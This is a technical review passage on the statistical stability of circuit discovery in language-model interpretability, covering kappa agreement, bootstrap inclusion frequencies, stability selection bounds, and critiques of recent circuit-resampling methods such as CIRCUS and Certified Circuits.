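The researchers split IOI into two templates. In one, the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and in the other it is always the second. For these separate templates, they did find good sheaves without the three edges. They take this as evidence that the core only seems indispensable because IOI combines two tasks. But splitting the templates also makes the task easier, because a circuit for one template can pick a name by its position without detecting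 which name is repeated. So success on the separate templates does not show that the model can do the combined task without the core.

The intact model may not use the core to do the task either. Head 10.7 is one of the heads that normally weaken GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. The three edges supply its value input but not its query or key, so it cannot use the text to decide where to attend. If it attends about equally to all earlier words and lowers the score of each name it attends to, it would lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, so the right name would end up with the higher score. This explanation is untested, but it illustrates how a subgraph could be accurate in isolation by using a head differently than the full model does.

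### Similar accuracy, unrelated errors

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence for interchangeable circuits. The study ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 small under thousands of specifications, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.04 and the mean was 0.14, compared with about 0.003 for random circuits of the median size. The circuits were also almost uncorrelated in which prompts they got right.

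Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of prompts. Given how often each circuit was right, chance would produce about 59.7% agreement, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different versions of one mechanism.

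For the smallest circuits, kappa can hardly be far from zero, whatever mechanism the full model uses. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy was as low as 51%, which is close to guessing. Two circuits that guess will agree about as often as expected by chance.

The larger circuits are more informative, since accuracy rose to 95% and agreement to 92%. Kappa still stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. But for accurate circuits, kappa depends almost entirely on whether their few errors coincide. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts and make independent errors agree on

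0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of them, and their kappa is zero. If both were right on every prompt, as the two low-overlap IOI sheaves were, kappa would be undefined, because chance agreement would be 100% as well. A low kappa therefore rules out circuits that are identical in their errors, but it doesn't rule out circuits that do the task in the same way and fail on different prompts.

The same calculation changes the interpretation of the Pythia results. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in models above 70 million parameters, and they take this as a sign that similar average accuracy does not hide differences on individual examples. But if the circuits' errors were independent, their average accuracies would produce 79–92% agreement. This comparison is rough because accuracy varies between circuits, but it suggests that kappa would be low for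 Pythia too, and that the two studies' data may differ less than their conclusions.

They also varied different things:

| Study | What differed between circuits | How the study compared function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | The words in the prompts | Accuracy on other prompts | Nearly equal |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | Random seed, with a penalty on overlap | Accuracy of each circuit in isolation | 100% for both IOI sheaves |
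| Mahale | Scoring method, ablation, corruption, metric, threshold, prompts and seed | Agreement on which prompts are right | κ = 0.015 |

Several of the settings that Mahale varied, such as the ablation and the metric, change what a circuit is meant to explain, so some of these differences are not instability. The combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 79% of the variance in log circuit size in that analysis. The Pythia study kept these settings fixed, so it could not detect such differences. It did change the discovery method, and the resulting circuits were far from interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits had an accuracy of 88%, compared with 2% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size.

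Comparing each circuit's logit difference on every prompt would be more informative than counting right and wrong answers, because it would also show whether accurate circuits have larger or smaller logit differences on the same prompts. The comparison would need to exclude circuits that cannot do the task and use the same ablation for all the others.

Even then, part of the disagreement would be about definitions. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits with different edges as one mechanism if they transfer across prompts and the model's internal states are interchangeable. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, the same algorithm in two different parts of a network counts as two incompatible explanations. The difference matters little for predicting the model's output, but it matters a great deal for disabling a behaviour by removing a circuit, because a second copy elsewhere in the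 network could still produce the behaviour.

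## How do bootstrap inclusion frequencies and stability selection work, and what do they guarantee?

Circuits from repeated runs differ, but some components appear in nearly every one. Two closely related statistical methods identify such reliable selections by rerunning the selection many times on resampled data and recording how often each variable is selected. Bootstrap inclusion frequencies are the resulting rates. Stability selection also applies a cutoff to these rates and, under certain assumptions, limits the expected number of variables kept by mistake.

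### Inclusion frequencies

The counting method comes from medical research. In *The bootstrap and identification of prognostic factors* (1985), Chen and George applied stepwise selection to 100 bootstrap samples from data on 224 patients with childhood leukaemia. Sauerbrei and Schumacher extended this into a method for building models in 1992. The basic algorithm is short:

1. Draw n cases at random, with replacement, from the n cases in the original data.
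2. Run the whole selection procedure on this bootstrap sample.
3. Record which variables it selects, and repeat the first two steps many times.
4. For each variable, divide the number of runs that selected it by the total number of runs.

Heinze and colleagues propose that software with automatic variable selection should routinely report such quantities, computed by repeating the entire selection process on each resample. If an analyst instead chooses a penalty or threshold on the full data and then holds it fixed, the frequencies leave out the variation that this choice adds.

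De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression*, returned to one of the datasets from the 1992 paper, on patients with a brain tumour called glioma. They ran backward elimination on 10,000 bootstrap samples and on 10,000 subsamples, each containing 63.2% of the 411 patients without repeats. Some of the inclusion frequencies were:

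| Variable | Bootstrap | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use of cortisone | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Epilepsy | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Time since first symptoms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Aphasia | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Age is clearly a stable choice, while cortisone and epilepsy are borderline. The algorithm provides no cutoff for deciding such cases. *Revisiting Pearl's influenza studies by bootstrapping for forward variable selection* calibrates one by adding an artificial noise variable to the data and measuring how often it is selected. This would not work the same way for a network, because a dummy edge with no influence on the output would score exactly zero on every prompt and so would not help the researcher judge edges near the cutoff.

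### Why bootstrap samples favour noise variables

The bootstrap frequencies in the table are higher, and the gap is proportionally largest for the variables that probably matter least. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) explain why in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*. Even if a variable has no effect, its estimated effect in the original data differs slightly from zero because of sampling noise. Bootstrap samples are drawn from the original data, so their estimates vary around this nonzero value, which adds a second source of noise with equal variance. The test statistic therefore has a variance of 2, but the test still uses the critical value for a variance of 1. As a result, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% selects the noise variable 17% of the time.

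A subsample drawn without replacement does not have this problem, because it is just a smaller sample from the population. The error rate stays at 5%, but the test loses some power to detect real effects.

De Bin and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in simulated data with 25 variables, six of which affected the outcome. Models from bootstrap samples contained 8.0 variables on average, and models from subsamples contained 5.3. Subsampling separated relevant variables from noise better overall, but its average of 5.3 is a sign that it missed some weak effects. Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020) found in *Selection of variables for multivariable models* that only subsampling estimates inclusion frequencies consistently, meaning that the estimates approach the right value as the data grow, so a larger dataset would not correct the bootstrap's bias.

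How much of this carries over to circuits depends on the selection rule. Suppose a method averages each edge's score over n prompts and keeps the top k edges, and the scores of one edge have variance σ² across prompts. Around the full-data average, the average over a bootstrap sample has variance

σ² / n

and the average over a random half of the prompts has variance

(σ² / (n/2)) × (1 − 1/2) = σ² / n

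The two kinds of resample therefore disturb the ranking about equally. Significance tests give wrong results on bootstrap samples because their formulas assume n independent cases, but a top-k rule does not need that assumption. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, likewise found that bootstrapping and half-size subsampling gave very similar estimates of selection probabilities, though most of their proofs apply only to subsampling.

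Repeated prompts can still cause problems if the procedure splits its data internally. Janitza and colleagues used cross-validation on bootstrap samples to decide how long to train a model. Copies of the same case appeared in both the training and the test part, which favoured models that were too complex. The same could happen to a learned-mask method that uses held-out prompts to choose its sparsity.

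### Stability selection and its error bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann made subsampling the basis of a selection rule:

1. Draw a random half of the data without replacement.
2. Run the selection procedure on it, at one setting of the penalty or at several.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and compute each variable's inclusion frequency at each setting.
4. Keep every variable whose highest frequency reaches a cutoff π.

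They report that results change little for cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9. In the bacterial data, where six genes were left unshuffled, at least four of the six now stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, compared with three under the lasso alone. If the compute needed for circuit discovery grows in proportion to the number of prompts, 100 runs on half the data take as much compute as 50 runs on all of it.

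The method's main attraction is a bound on the number of errors. Let V be the number of irrelevant variables that stability selection keeps, p the number of candidates, and q the average number that one half-data run selects (at any of the settings, if there are several). For a cutoff above one half,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the bound on expected false selections is:

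| Edges per run (q) | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 154 | 62 | 38 |

Because q is squared, making circuits five times as large raises the bound 25-fold. To keep the bound at one false edge with a cutoff of 0.9, each run could select no more than 161 edges. The bound also limits the number of false edges rather than their proportion. Thirty-eight false edges would be a minor problem if 600 edges passed the cutoff, but if only 40 passed, the bound would allow nearly all of them to be false.

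The derivation is easiest to follow with pairs of disjoint halves of the data. Consider a variable that a run on half the data selects with probability r. The two halves of a pair contain different cases, so the runs on them are independent, and both select the variable with probability r². If the variable's overall frequency is at least π, both halves must have selected it in at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. With π = 0.9, that is 80% of them. This share is r² on average, and a nonnegative quantity with that average can reach 2π − 1 with a probability of at most

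r² / (2π − 1)

by Markov's inequality. If every irrelevant variable has r ≤ q/p, and there are at most p of them, adding up these limits gives the bound on E(V).

Meinshausen and Bühlmann need two assumptions to conclude that r ≤ q/p. The selection procedure must be no worse than random guessing, which is a mild requirement. The irrelevant variables must also be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections, so they must all have the same chance of selection.

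### Are irrelevant components exchangeable?

In a layered network, they almost certainly are not. Under EAP, for example, all edges that leave a node at the same position share the same change in output, so a large change tends to raise all their scores, whether or not the edges matter for the task. Some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, rank highly across different tasks, while others have very little chance of selection in any task.

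When exchangeability fails, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose a method selects the same 200 edges in every run. One hundred of them matter, and the method overrates the other 100 because of a constant error in its gradient approximation. The method does far better than guessing, but all 200 edges have an inclusion frequency of 1, so they all pass a cutoff of 0.9. At that cutoff, the formula allows 1.5 false selections on average, but the method makes 100.

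Defining "irrelevant" is also difficult. Almost no edge in a transformer has an effect of exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold below which a mean effect counts as irrelevant. Edges just under the threshold are much more likely to be selected than edges far below it, so the irrelevant edges cannot be exchangeable.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, but report that the bound held up well in their numerical examples with real data. One demonstration resembles circuit discovery because the task was to choose among the 12,720 possible edges between 160 genes. After they shuffled each gene's values separately, so that no true edges remained, stability selection kept very few edges or none. This is a favourable test, however, because independent shuffling also removes the differences between irrelevant variables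 that would violate the assumption.

Resampling the data also does little about consistent errors. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example like Zhao and Yu's, in which the lasso always selects an irrelevant variable that is correlated with two relevant ones, so subsampling alone would give it a high selection frequency. Their remedy is the randomised lasso, which also varies the penalty on each variable at random from run to run. The irrelevant variable then appears much less often, while the relevant ones still appear almost every time. They prove that, for linear models, this version can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, under a weaker condition on the correlations. For circuits, the example suggests that exposing a constant scoring error requires varying or replacing the score, because new subsets of prompts will reproduce the error.

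### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth remove the exchangeability assumption by changing what counts as an error. They define a variable's selection probability as its chance of being selected by a single run on half the data, and count it as an error to select a variable whose selection probability is low. They see little use in dividing variables precisely into relevant and irrelevant ones.

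Their method, complementary pairs stability selection, splits the data at random into two disjoint halves and runs the procedure on both. It repeats this with B different splits and computes each variable's frequency over all 2B runs. They recommend B = 50. For any limit θ and any cutoff π above one half, they prove that

E(low-probability variables kept) ≤ θ / (2π − 1) × E(low-probability variables in one run)

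where "low-probability" means a selection probability of at most θ. The theorem holds for any selection procedure, however poor, and for any number of pairs, even one.

If θ is set to q/p, the right-hand side is at most q²/((2π − 1)p), the same as before, so it is again 1.5 for 200 edges per run and a cutoff of 0.9. But it now means that, on average, at most 1.5 of the edges kept will be ones that a run on half the prompts selects less than about 0.6% of the time. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes this as the drawback of dropping the assumptions, because the theorem no longer limits the number of irrelevant variables. In the example with 100 overrated edges, all of them have a selection probability of 1, so they do not count as errors. The theorem still holds, but it does not limit how many of them are kept.

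The pairs argument also gives a limit for each component separately, which is often more informative. With a cutoff of 0.9:

| Chance of selection in one half-data run | Maximum chance of passing the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | no useful limit |

These are worst-case limits. Shah and Samworth obtain tighter ones by assuming that the share of pairs in which both halves select a variable has a single-peaked distribution. With B = 50, this lowers the limit from 1.5 edges to about 0.5. A somewhat stronger assumption about the distribution's shape lowers it further. In data on 1,908 genes from 62 colon tissue samples, they selected eight genes per run and limited the expected number of low-probability genes in the final selection to 0.1. They ended up with an average of 0.5 genes using the worst-case bound and 2.3 using the stronger assumption.

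Shah and Samworth also prove a matching limit on the number of high-probability variables that the method misses, but it requires a cutoff below one half, so a high cutoff comes with no guarantee about what it leaves out. A researcher could use both results by treating frequencies above 0.9 as reliable inclusions, frequencies below 0.1 as reliable exclusions, and those between as undecided. If a run on half the data has a 90% chance of selecting a component, that component's frequency would have at most about a 1% chance of falling below 0.1.

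This version suits circuits better because it doesn't need a true support, and because it applies to ACDC or learned masks as readily as to the lasso. It still has conditions, and careless resampling can break them:

- The prompts must be independent draws from one population. If a dataset has many prompts but only a few templates, the guarantee covers new prompts from those templates and not new templates. Shah and Samworth allow stratified subsamples, which keep the proportions of known groups fixed, so each half could contain the same mix of templates. The result then applies to that mix.
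- Each run may use only its own half of the data. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which extends the bound to procedures with added noise, spells out that the analyst must either fix the settings in advance or choose them from that half alone. Choosing k by looking at all the prompts would violate this.
- Any random noise must be drawn separately for each half. For a learned-mask method, this means using a new seed for every run.

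### When interchangeable components split the vote

Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough for a task, and that a discovery method always keeps exactly one of them. Over 100 runs, the results might be:

| | B selected | B not selected |
|---|---|---|
| **A selected** | 0 | 52 |
| **A not selected** | 48 | 0 |

Both components' frequencies are far below a cutoff of 0.9, so stability selection drops both, even though every run contained one or the other. The resulting circuit may be unable to do the task. With five perfect substitutes, each frequency would be about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from the frequencies of unimportant components. This doesn't violate any of the error bounds, because at this cutoff they limit only errors among the components the method keeps.

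De Bin and colleagues call this alternate selection, and it occurred in their simulation between two variables that had real effects and a correlation of 0.55. Under subsampling, the variables were selected in 26% and 24% of runs, but both were selected in only 0.8%, compared with about 6% if the selections had been independent. At least one of the two was selected in 50% of runs. Their individual frequencies were also low for other reasons, including that the characteristics they recorded were rare.

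The tables of joint selections come from Sauerbrei and Schumacher, who chose a final model using both how often each variable was selected and the dependence between variables. Sauerbrei and colleagues write that such dependencies still seem to be widely ignored in practice.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition of inclusion frequency also covers sets of variables. They suggest counting how often a run selects at least one member of a set of functionally related variables. In the table above, the set {A, B} has a frequency of 1.00 and passes any cutoff, so a report would list "A or B" rather than omit both. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) develops the idea for clusters of correlated variables.

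Shah and Samworth's theorem extends to groups, because a rule that selects a group whenever it selects any of its members is itself a selection procedure, and the theorem places no conditions on the procedure. However, the researcher has to define the groups without using the data that the runs resample, so the bound would not be valid for sets found by searching the results for high joint frequencies.

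Large groups can also reach high frequencies by chance. If 20 unrelated edges each appear independently in 10% of runs, at least one of them appears in 88%. Researchers should therefore compare the group's frequency with the value expected under independence. For A and B, that value would be 75%, compared with the observed 100%. They can also check how often several members appear together, since perfect substitutes should almost never do so.

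In regression, analysts usually group variables by correlation. Correlation is less reliable for grouping network components, because two heads can have similar activations but send their output to different places. A better method is to remove two components, A and B, one at a time and then together, on prompts set aside for this test. If the model still does the task when either one is removed but fails when both are, A and B can replace each other in the intact model.

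### A chance-corrected measure for whole circuits

Inclusion frequencies describe individual components, but a single number for the stability of the whole selection is often useful too. The average Jaccard index is one option, though it is hard to compare across circuit sizes because its chance level in GPT-2 small rises from 0.005 for circuits of 300 edges to 0.10 for circuits of 6,000 edges.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed a measure that corrects for this. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, give it as

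stability = 1 − (average of s² over all p components) / ((q/p)(1 − q/p))

Here s² is the sample variance of a component's selection record, which is 1 for each run that selected it and 0 for each run that did not. With B runs and an inclusion frequency f, s² equals f(1 − f) × B/(B − 1). The denominator is the variance every component would have if the runs selected the same number of components completely at random.

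In the toy graph used earlier to illustrate the Jaccard index, four runs each kept three of the five edges, with inclusion frequencies of 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The variances are 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.167. The denominator is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so

stability = 1 − 0.167 / 0.24 = 0.31

A value of 1 means every run selected the same components, and random selection gives 0 on average. Nogueira and colleagues call values above 0.75 excellent and values below 0.4 poor. The toy result is poor by these thresholds, even though its average Jaccard index was 0.58. The thresholds come from a general guideline on agreement between raters, and Nouraie and Muller call the 0.75 threshold somewhat arbitrary.

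The measure works when runs select different numbers of components, which matters for threshold methods such as ACDC. Its correction for chance hardly changes the result for sparse circuits. For example, two 300-edge circuits in GPT-2 small that share 240 edges have a stability of 0.80, which is also the fraction of edges they share. The correction assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected by chance, so it doesn't account for edges that appear in circuits for almost any task. A high value may partly reflect those edges.

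The estimate is approximately normally distributed when the number of runs is large, so a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of resamples. Thousands of resamples of the same 50 prompts would make it very narrow, but another 50 prompts might give a noticeably different estimate. Nouraie and Muller judge how many subsamples are enough by when the estimate stabilizes, which does not show that there are enough data.

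### What an inclusion frequency does not measure

An inclusion frequency of 0.9 means that the component was selected in 90% of the resamples. This is different from a 90% probability that the component matters, because calculating that probability would require a definition of "matters" and a prior probability, and the resampling algorithm uses neither. In the earlier example, the 100 overrated edges had frequencies of 1 even though they did not matter, while A and B had frequencies near one half even though the task needed one of them.

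Wallisch and colleagues define the inclusion frequency as a property of a selection procedure applied to samples of a given size. The same component can therefore have very different frequencies without any change in the network. Suppose that a method keeps every edge with an average effect above 0.50 logits, and that effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. The expected frequencies over fresh samples are:

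| Mean effect of the edge | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 0.70 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An edge's inclusion frequency measures how clearly its effect lies on one side of the cutoff, given the amount of data, not how large the effect is. With 800 prompts, the edges with effects of 0.45 and 0.55 have frequencies close to 0 and 1, although their effects are nearly the same. The edges with effects of 0.70 and 2.00 have the same frequency, although one effect is almost three times the other.

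Each run in stability selection uses only half the data. Shah and Samworth note that the resulting selection frequencies are unbiased estimates for samples of size n/2, but generally biased for samples of size n. With 200 prompts, the edge with an effect of 0.55 would have an expected frequency of 0.84 rather than 0.92. Its frequency would fall below a cutoff of 0.9 in about 45% of datasets, although a run on all 200 prompts would miss the edge in only 8%.

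## What happens when resampling methods are applied to circuits?

Three recent methods apply repeated selection to circuits, though none is stability selection in its original form. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) bootstraps the prompts to find edges whose scores have a reliable sign. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and varies the pruning thresholds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes prompts at random, counts how many of the resulting circuits contain each component, and leaves out components on which the circuits disagree.

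### Filtering edges by the sign of their scores

A positive EAP-IG score means that an edge helps the model perform the task, and a negative score means that it hurts performance. Nikankin and colleagues computed the scores on ten samples of data for the same task. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, as did 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

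These are mostly edges with scores close to zero relative to their standard error. If the ten samples were bootstrap samples, an edge two standard errors from zero would have about a 21% chance of changing sign at least once, and an edge three standard errors from zero would have about a 1% chance. The 9.1% is therefore a poor measure of how reliably a method selects the strongest edges.

To remove unstable edges, the researchers draw ten bootstrap datasets and compute every edge's score on each. They form a confidence interval around each edge's mean score and keep the edge only if the whole interval lies on the same side of a fixed threshold as the mean. The mean becomes the edge's final score, and a separate algorithm builds the circuit.

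They tested the filter on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which uses two metrics based on the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, so a circuit that outperforms the full model raises it. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases with any departure from the full model's behaviour. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. The table compares the usual greedy construction with and without the filter on the validation data.

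| Task and model | CPR, greedy | CPR, filtered | CMD, greedy | CMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

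The filter raised CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, once by a factor of 11, possibly because it permanently discards edges, so even the largest circuits lack them. Each of these edges may be weak, but together they could affect how well a circuit matches the full model. For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues chose a different method that doesn't use the bootstrap. For CPR, they combined the filter with an integer linear program, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. On the test data, this combination beat the baseline in four of the six cases.

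Neither grade measures stability. The experiments do not compare filtered circuits from different datasets, so they do not show whether the filter makes the selection more reproducible.

The integer program reached much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Bootstrapping can't correct this error if it is the same in every sample. Another entry in the competition, also titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined three EAP-based methods with a version of Edge Pruning and had the best overall results on both CPR and CMD. This is consistent with scoring error being the main obstacle, although a ranking by faithfulness does not show whether the combined circuits are more stable.

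### An interval that is too narrow

The filter's confidence interval has a statistical problem that Nikankin and colleagues do not discuss. With B bootstrap runs, they calculate the interval as

μ ± 1.96 σ / √B

where μ is the mean of an edge's scores over the runs and σ is their standard deviation. (They write τ instead of B.) Each of these scores is already an average over a whole resampled dataset. The spread of such averages is the bootstrap's estimate of the standard error, so a 95% interval should be

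μ ± 1.96 σ

Dividing the standard deviation across B resampled runs by √B estimates how close their mean is to the mean of infinitely many runs on the same prompts. It doesn't measure how much the score would vary with other prompts. For a score that averages over prompts, the mean of infinitely many runs is the score on the full dataset, which a researcher can compute exactly without resampling.

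With ten runs, the interval extends only 0.62σ on either side of the mean. A normal distribution has about 46% of its area within that distance of its centre, so the nominal 95% interval behaves like a 46% interval. (The true figure is slightly lower, because ten runs give only rough estimates of μ and σ.) The error grows with the number of runs:

| Bootstrap runs | Half-width of the interval | Actual coverage | Chance that an edge with no average effect passes |
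|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88σ | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.62σ | 46% | 54% |
| 15 | 0.51σ | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 16% | 84% |

The last column assumes that the fixed threshold is zero. More bootstrap runs loosen the filter until nearly every edge passes, whereas they normally make an interval more accurate. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 runs and found no consistent trend in CPR.

This calculation uses the formula printed in the paper, and the code could differ. It does not affect the benchmark results, which measure what the filter did, whatever its nominal confidence level. A correct interval would remove more edges, which might raise CPR further or make CMD worse. But the printed formula does not establish the signs of the surviving edges with 95% confidence. Even a correct 95% filter would allow many errors across a whole graph. If 10,000 edges had no average effect, about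 500 would pass it, compared with about 5,400 under the printed formula.

### Varying the thresholds on one graph

CIRCUS addresses a different source of instability, the analyst's choice of pruning threshold. It starts from an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrives at one predicted token on one prompt. Most nodes are features extracted by cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to stand in for the model's MLP blocks in a more interpretable form. Each edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another.

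Analysts prune such graphs with two thresholds. A node threshold of 0.8 keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, and an edge threshold does the same for edges. Parekh prunes the same graph under several pairs of thresholds and calculates each edge's inclusion frequency over the resulting views. The frequencies divide the edges into three tiers:

- core, in every view
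- contingent, in at least half of the views but not all
- noise, in fewer than half

The core is the circuit that CIRCUS reports, and the contingent edges are possible alternatives to list alongside it.

This adds information only if the views are not nested. Suppose three settings keep the top 100, 500 and 2,000 edges of one ranking. Every edge in the smallest set is also in the other two, so the core is the top 100 and the frequencies add no information to the ranking. Parekh confirmed this on the model Gemma-2-2B, where the core from three nested settings was identical to a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts.

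The remedy is to move the two thresholds in opposite directions. Setting them to 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 keeps more nodes but a smaller share of the edges. With nine such settings, the core matched a single setting's circuit on eight of the 50 Gemma prompts and on none of the 20 Llama-3.2-1B prompts. The views differed considerably, with a mean Jaccard index of about a third.

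The core may still be less novel than this suggests. If the two thresholds acted independently, the edges that survive both of the settings above would be the same as those from a single stricter setting, 0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. Parekh's comparison covers only settings in the chosen family, so it would not detect such a match. In practice the match may not be exact, because removing nodes can change the influence of the remaining edges. Running the stricter setting would be an easy way to check how closely the two sets of edges match.

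The core from nine settings retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama, and the core from the three nested settings retained 82% and 89%. The best single setting for each prompt retained more than the core on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts, but an analyst would not know in advance which setting is best.

### Do the stable edges matter more?

Parekh tested the core with activation patching on 20 prompts. For each prompt, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that other answer.

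| Nodes patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| All nodes in any view | 34.2 |
| Core nodes | 19.4 |
| As many random nodes | 6.8 |
| As many nodes with similar influence | 1.6 |

The core nodes have a large causal effect, 57% of the effect of all the nodes together. Oddly, nodes matched on influence did worse than random ones. Perhaps the core already contained most of the influential nodes, which left only poor matches.

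The test supports the consensus method less directly, because it patches nodes, while the inclusion frequencies are for edges. The difference of 17.8 between core and matched nodes also appears in Parekh's summary of the analysis with three settings. If the core in the patching test came from those nested settings, the test validates the strictest threshold, and taking a consensus added nothing to the result.

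The same summary gives a rank correlation of 0.29 between an edge's inclusion frequency and an approximate measure of the effect of ablating it. Ties partly explain the low value, because with three settings a selected edge can have only three frequencies, and 73% of the edges had the lowest one. If the correlation covered all these edges, its highest possible value would be about 0.77. But 0.29 is still weak, so frequency across thresholds is a poor substitute for measuring an edge's effect.

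Frequency was much more closely related to the graph's own measure of influence. Across a grid of 25 settings, edges that appeared in every view had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that appeared in only one. This is almost inevitable, because the thresholds select edges by influence.

The tiers also depend on which settings the analyst includes. Adding one very strict setting would shrink the core by removing edges that had survived all the others. The copying study in Pythia avoided a similar problem by keeping edges found in at least three of five conditions. In the analysis with three settings, the contingent tier carried 45% of the total influence, which a report listing only the core would omit.

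CIRCUS prunes one graph for one prompt under a fixed list of settings and does not resample data, so its frequencies do not estimate whether an edge would reappear on another prompt. Parekh acknowledges that the frequencies carry no formal error guarantee, because a fixed list of settings is not a random sample. The bound from stability selection therefore does not apply. The advantage of CIRCUS is speed, since pruning a finished graph many times added only 5.5% to the running time.

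### Deleting prompts and counting votes

Certified Circuits does vary the data. Anani and colleagues developed it in response to the instability that Méloux and colleagues and others had measured. The algorithm wraps around any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability p_del.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record each component's inclusion frequency.
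4. Certify a component as "in" if its frequency is reliably above a cutoff τ, certify it as "out" if its frequency is reliably below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain.

"Reliably" means that a statistical test, corrected for the number of components, rules out a true frequency on the wrong side of the cutoff. The final circuit consists of the components certified for inclusion.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a prompt. According to the theorem, with 99.9% confidence, every certified decision stays the same for any dataset within r edits of the original, where

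r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 the numerator is log 0.55 = −0.598. With p_del = 0.6, the ratio is −0.598/−0.511 = 1.17, so r = 1. With p_del = 0.99, it is −0.598/−0.01005 = 59.5, so r = 59.

The formula comes from Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, who devised it to protect malware detectors against attackers who alter a file's bytes. The idea is easiest to see for replacements. Suppose that someone replaces r prompts. With probability p_del to the power r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the discovery method receives the same prompts as it would have before the change. Only the other runs can turn out differently, so a component's frequency μ can fall by at most

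1 − p_del^r

The component keeps its majority as long as μ minus this amount is at least one half. Setting μ = τ and solving for r gives the formula. Huang and colleagues prove that it also covers insertions and deletions.

### What does the proof secure?

The derivation shows only that an edit won't change the majority vote, which is weaker than what the theorem claims. A component must have a frequency above τ to be in the certified circuit, and an edit can push that frequency below τ while the component still has a majority. The algorithm would then abstain, and the component would leave the circuit.

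For example, suppose a discovery method selects an edge unless one particular odd prompt is in its sample. The original dataset does not contain that prompt, so the edge's frequency is 1 and the algorithm certifies it. If one ordinary prompt is then replaced with the odd one, and p_del = 0.6, the odd prompt is absent from 60% of runs and the edge's frequency falls to 0.60. That is still a majority but far below 0.95, so a single edit removes the edge from the circuit even though r = 1.

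For an edge that every run selects, the number of edits guaranteed to leave it above the cutoff is the largest r for which p_del^r exceeds τ. With τ = 0.95, this number is zero for p_del = 0.6 and five for p_del = 0.99, whereas the stated radii are 1 and 59. Correctly stated, the theorem guarantees that no component certified as in will lose its majority within r edits, and that none certified as out will gain one.

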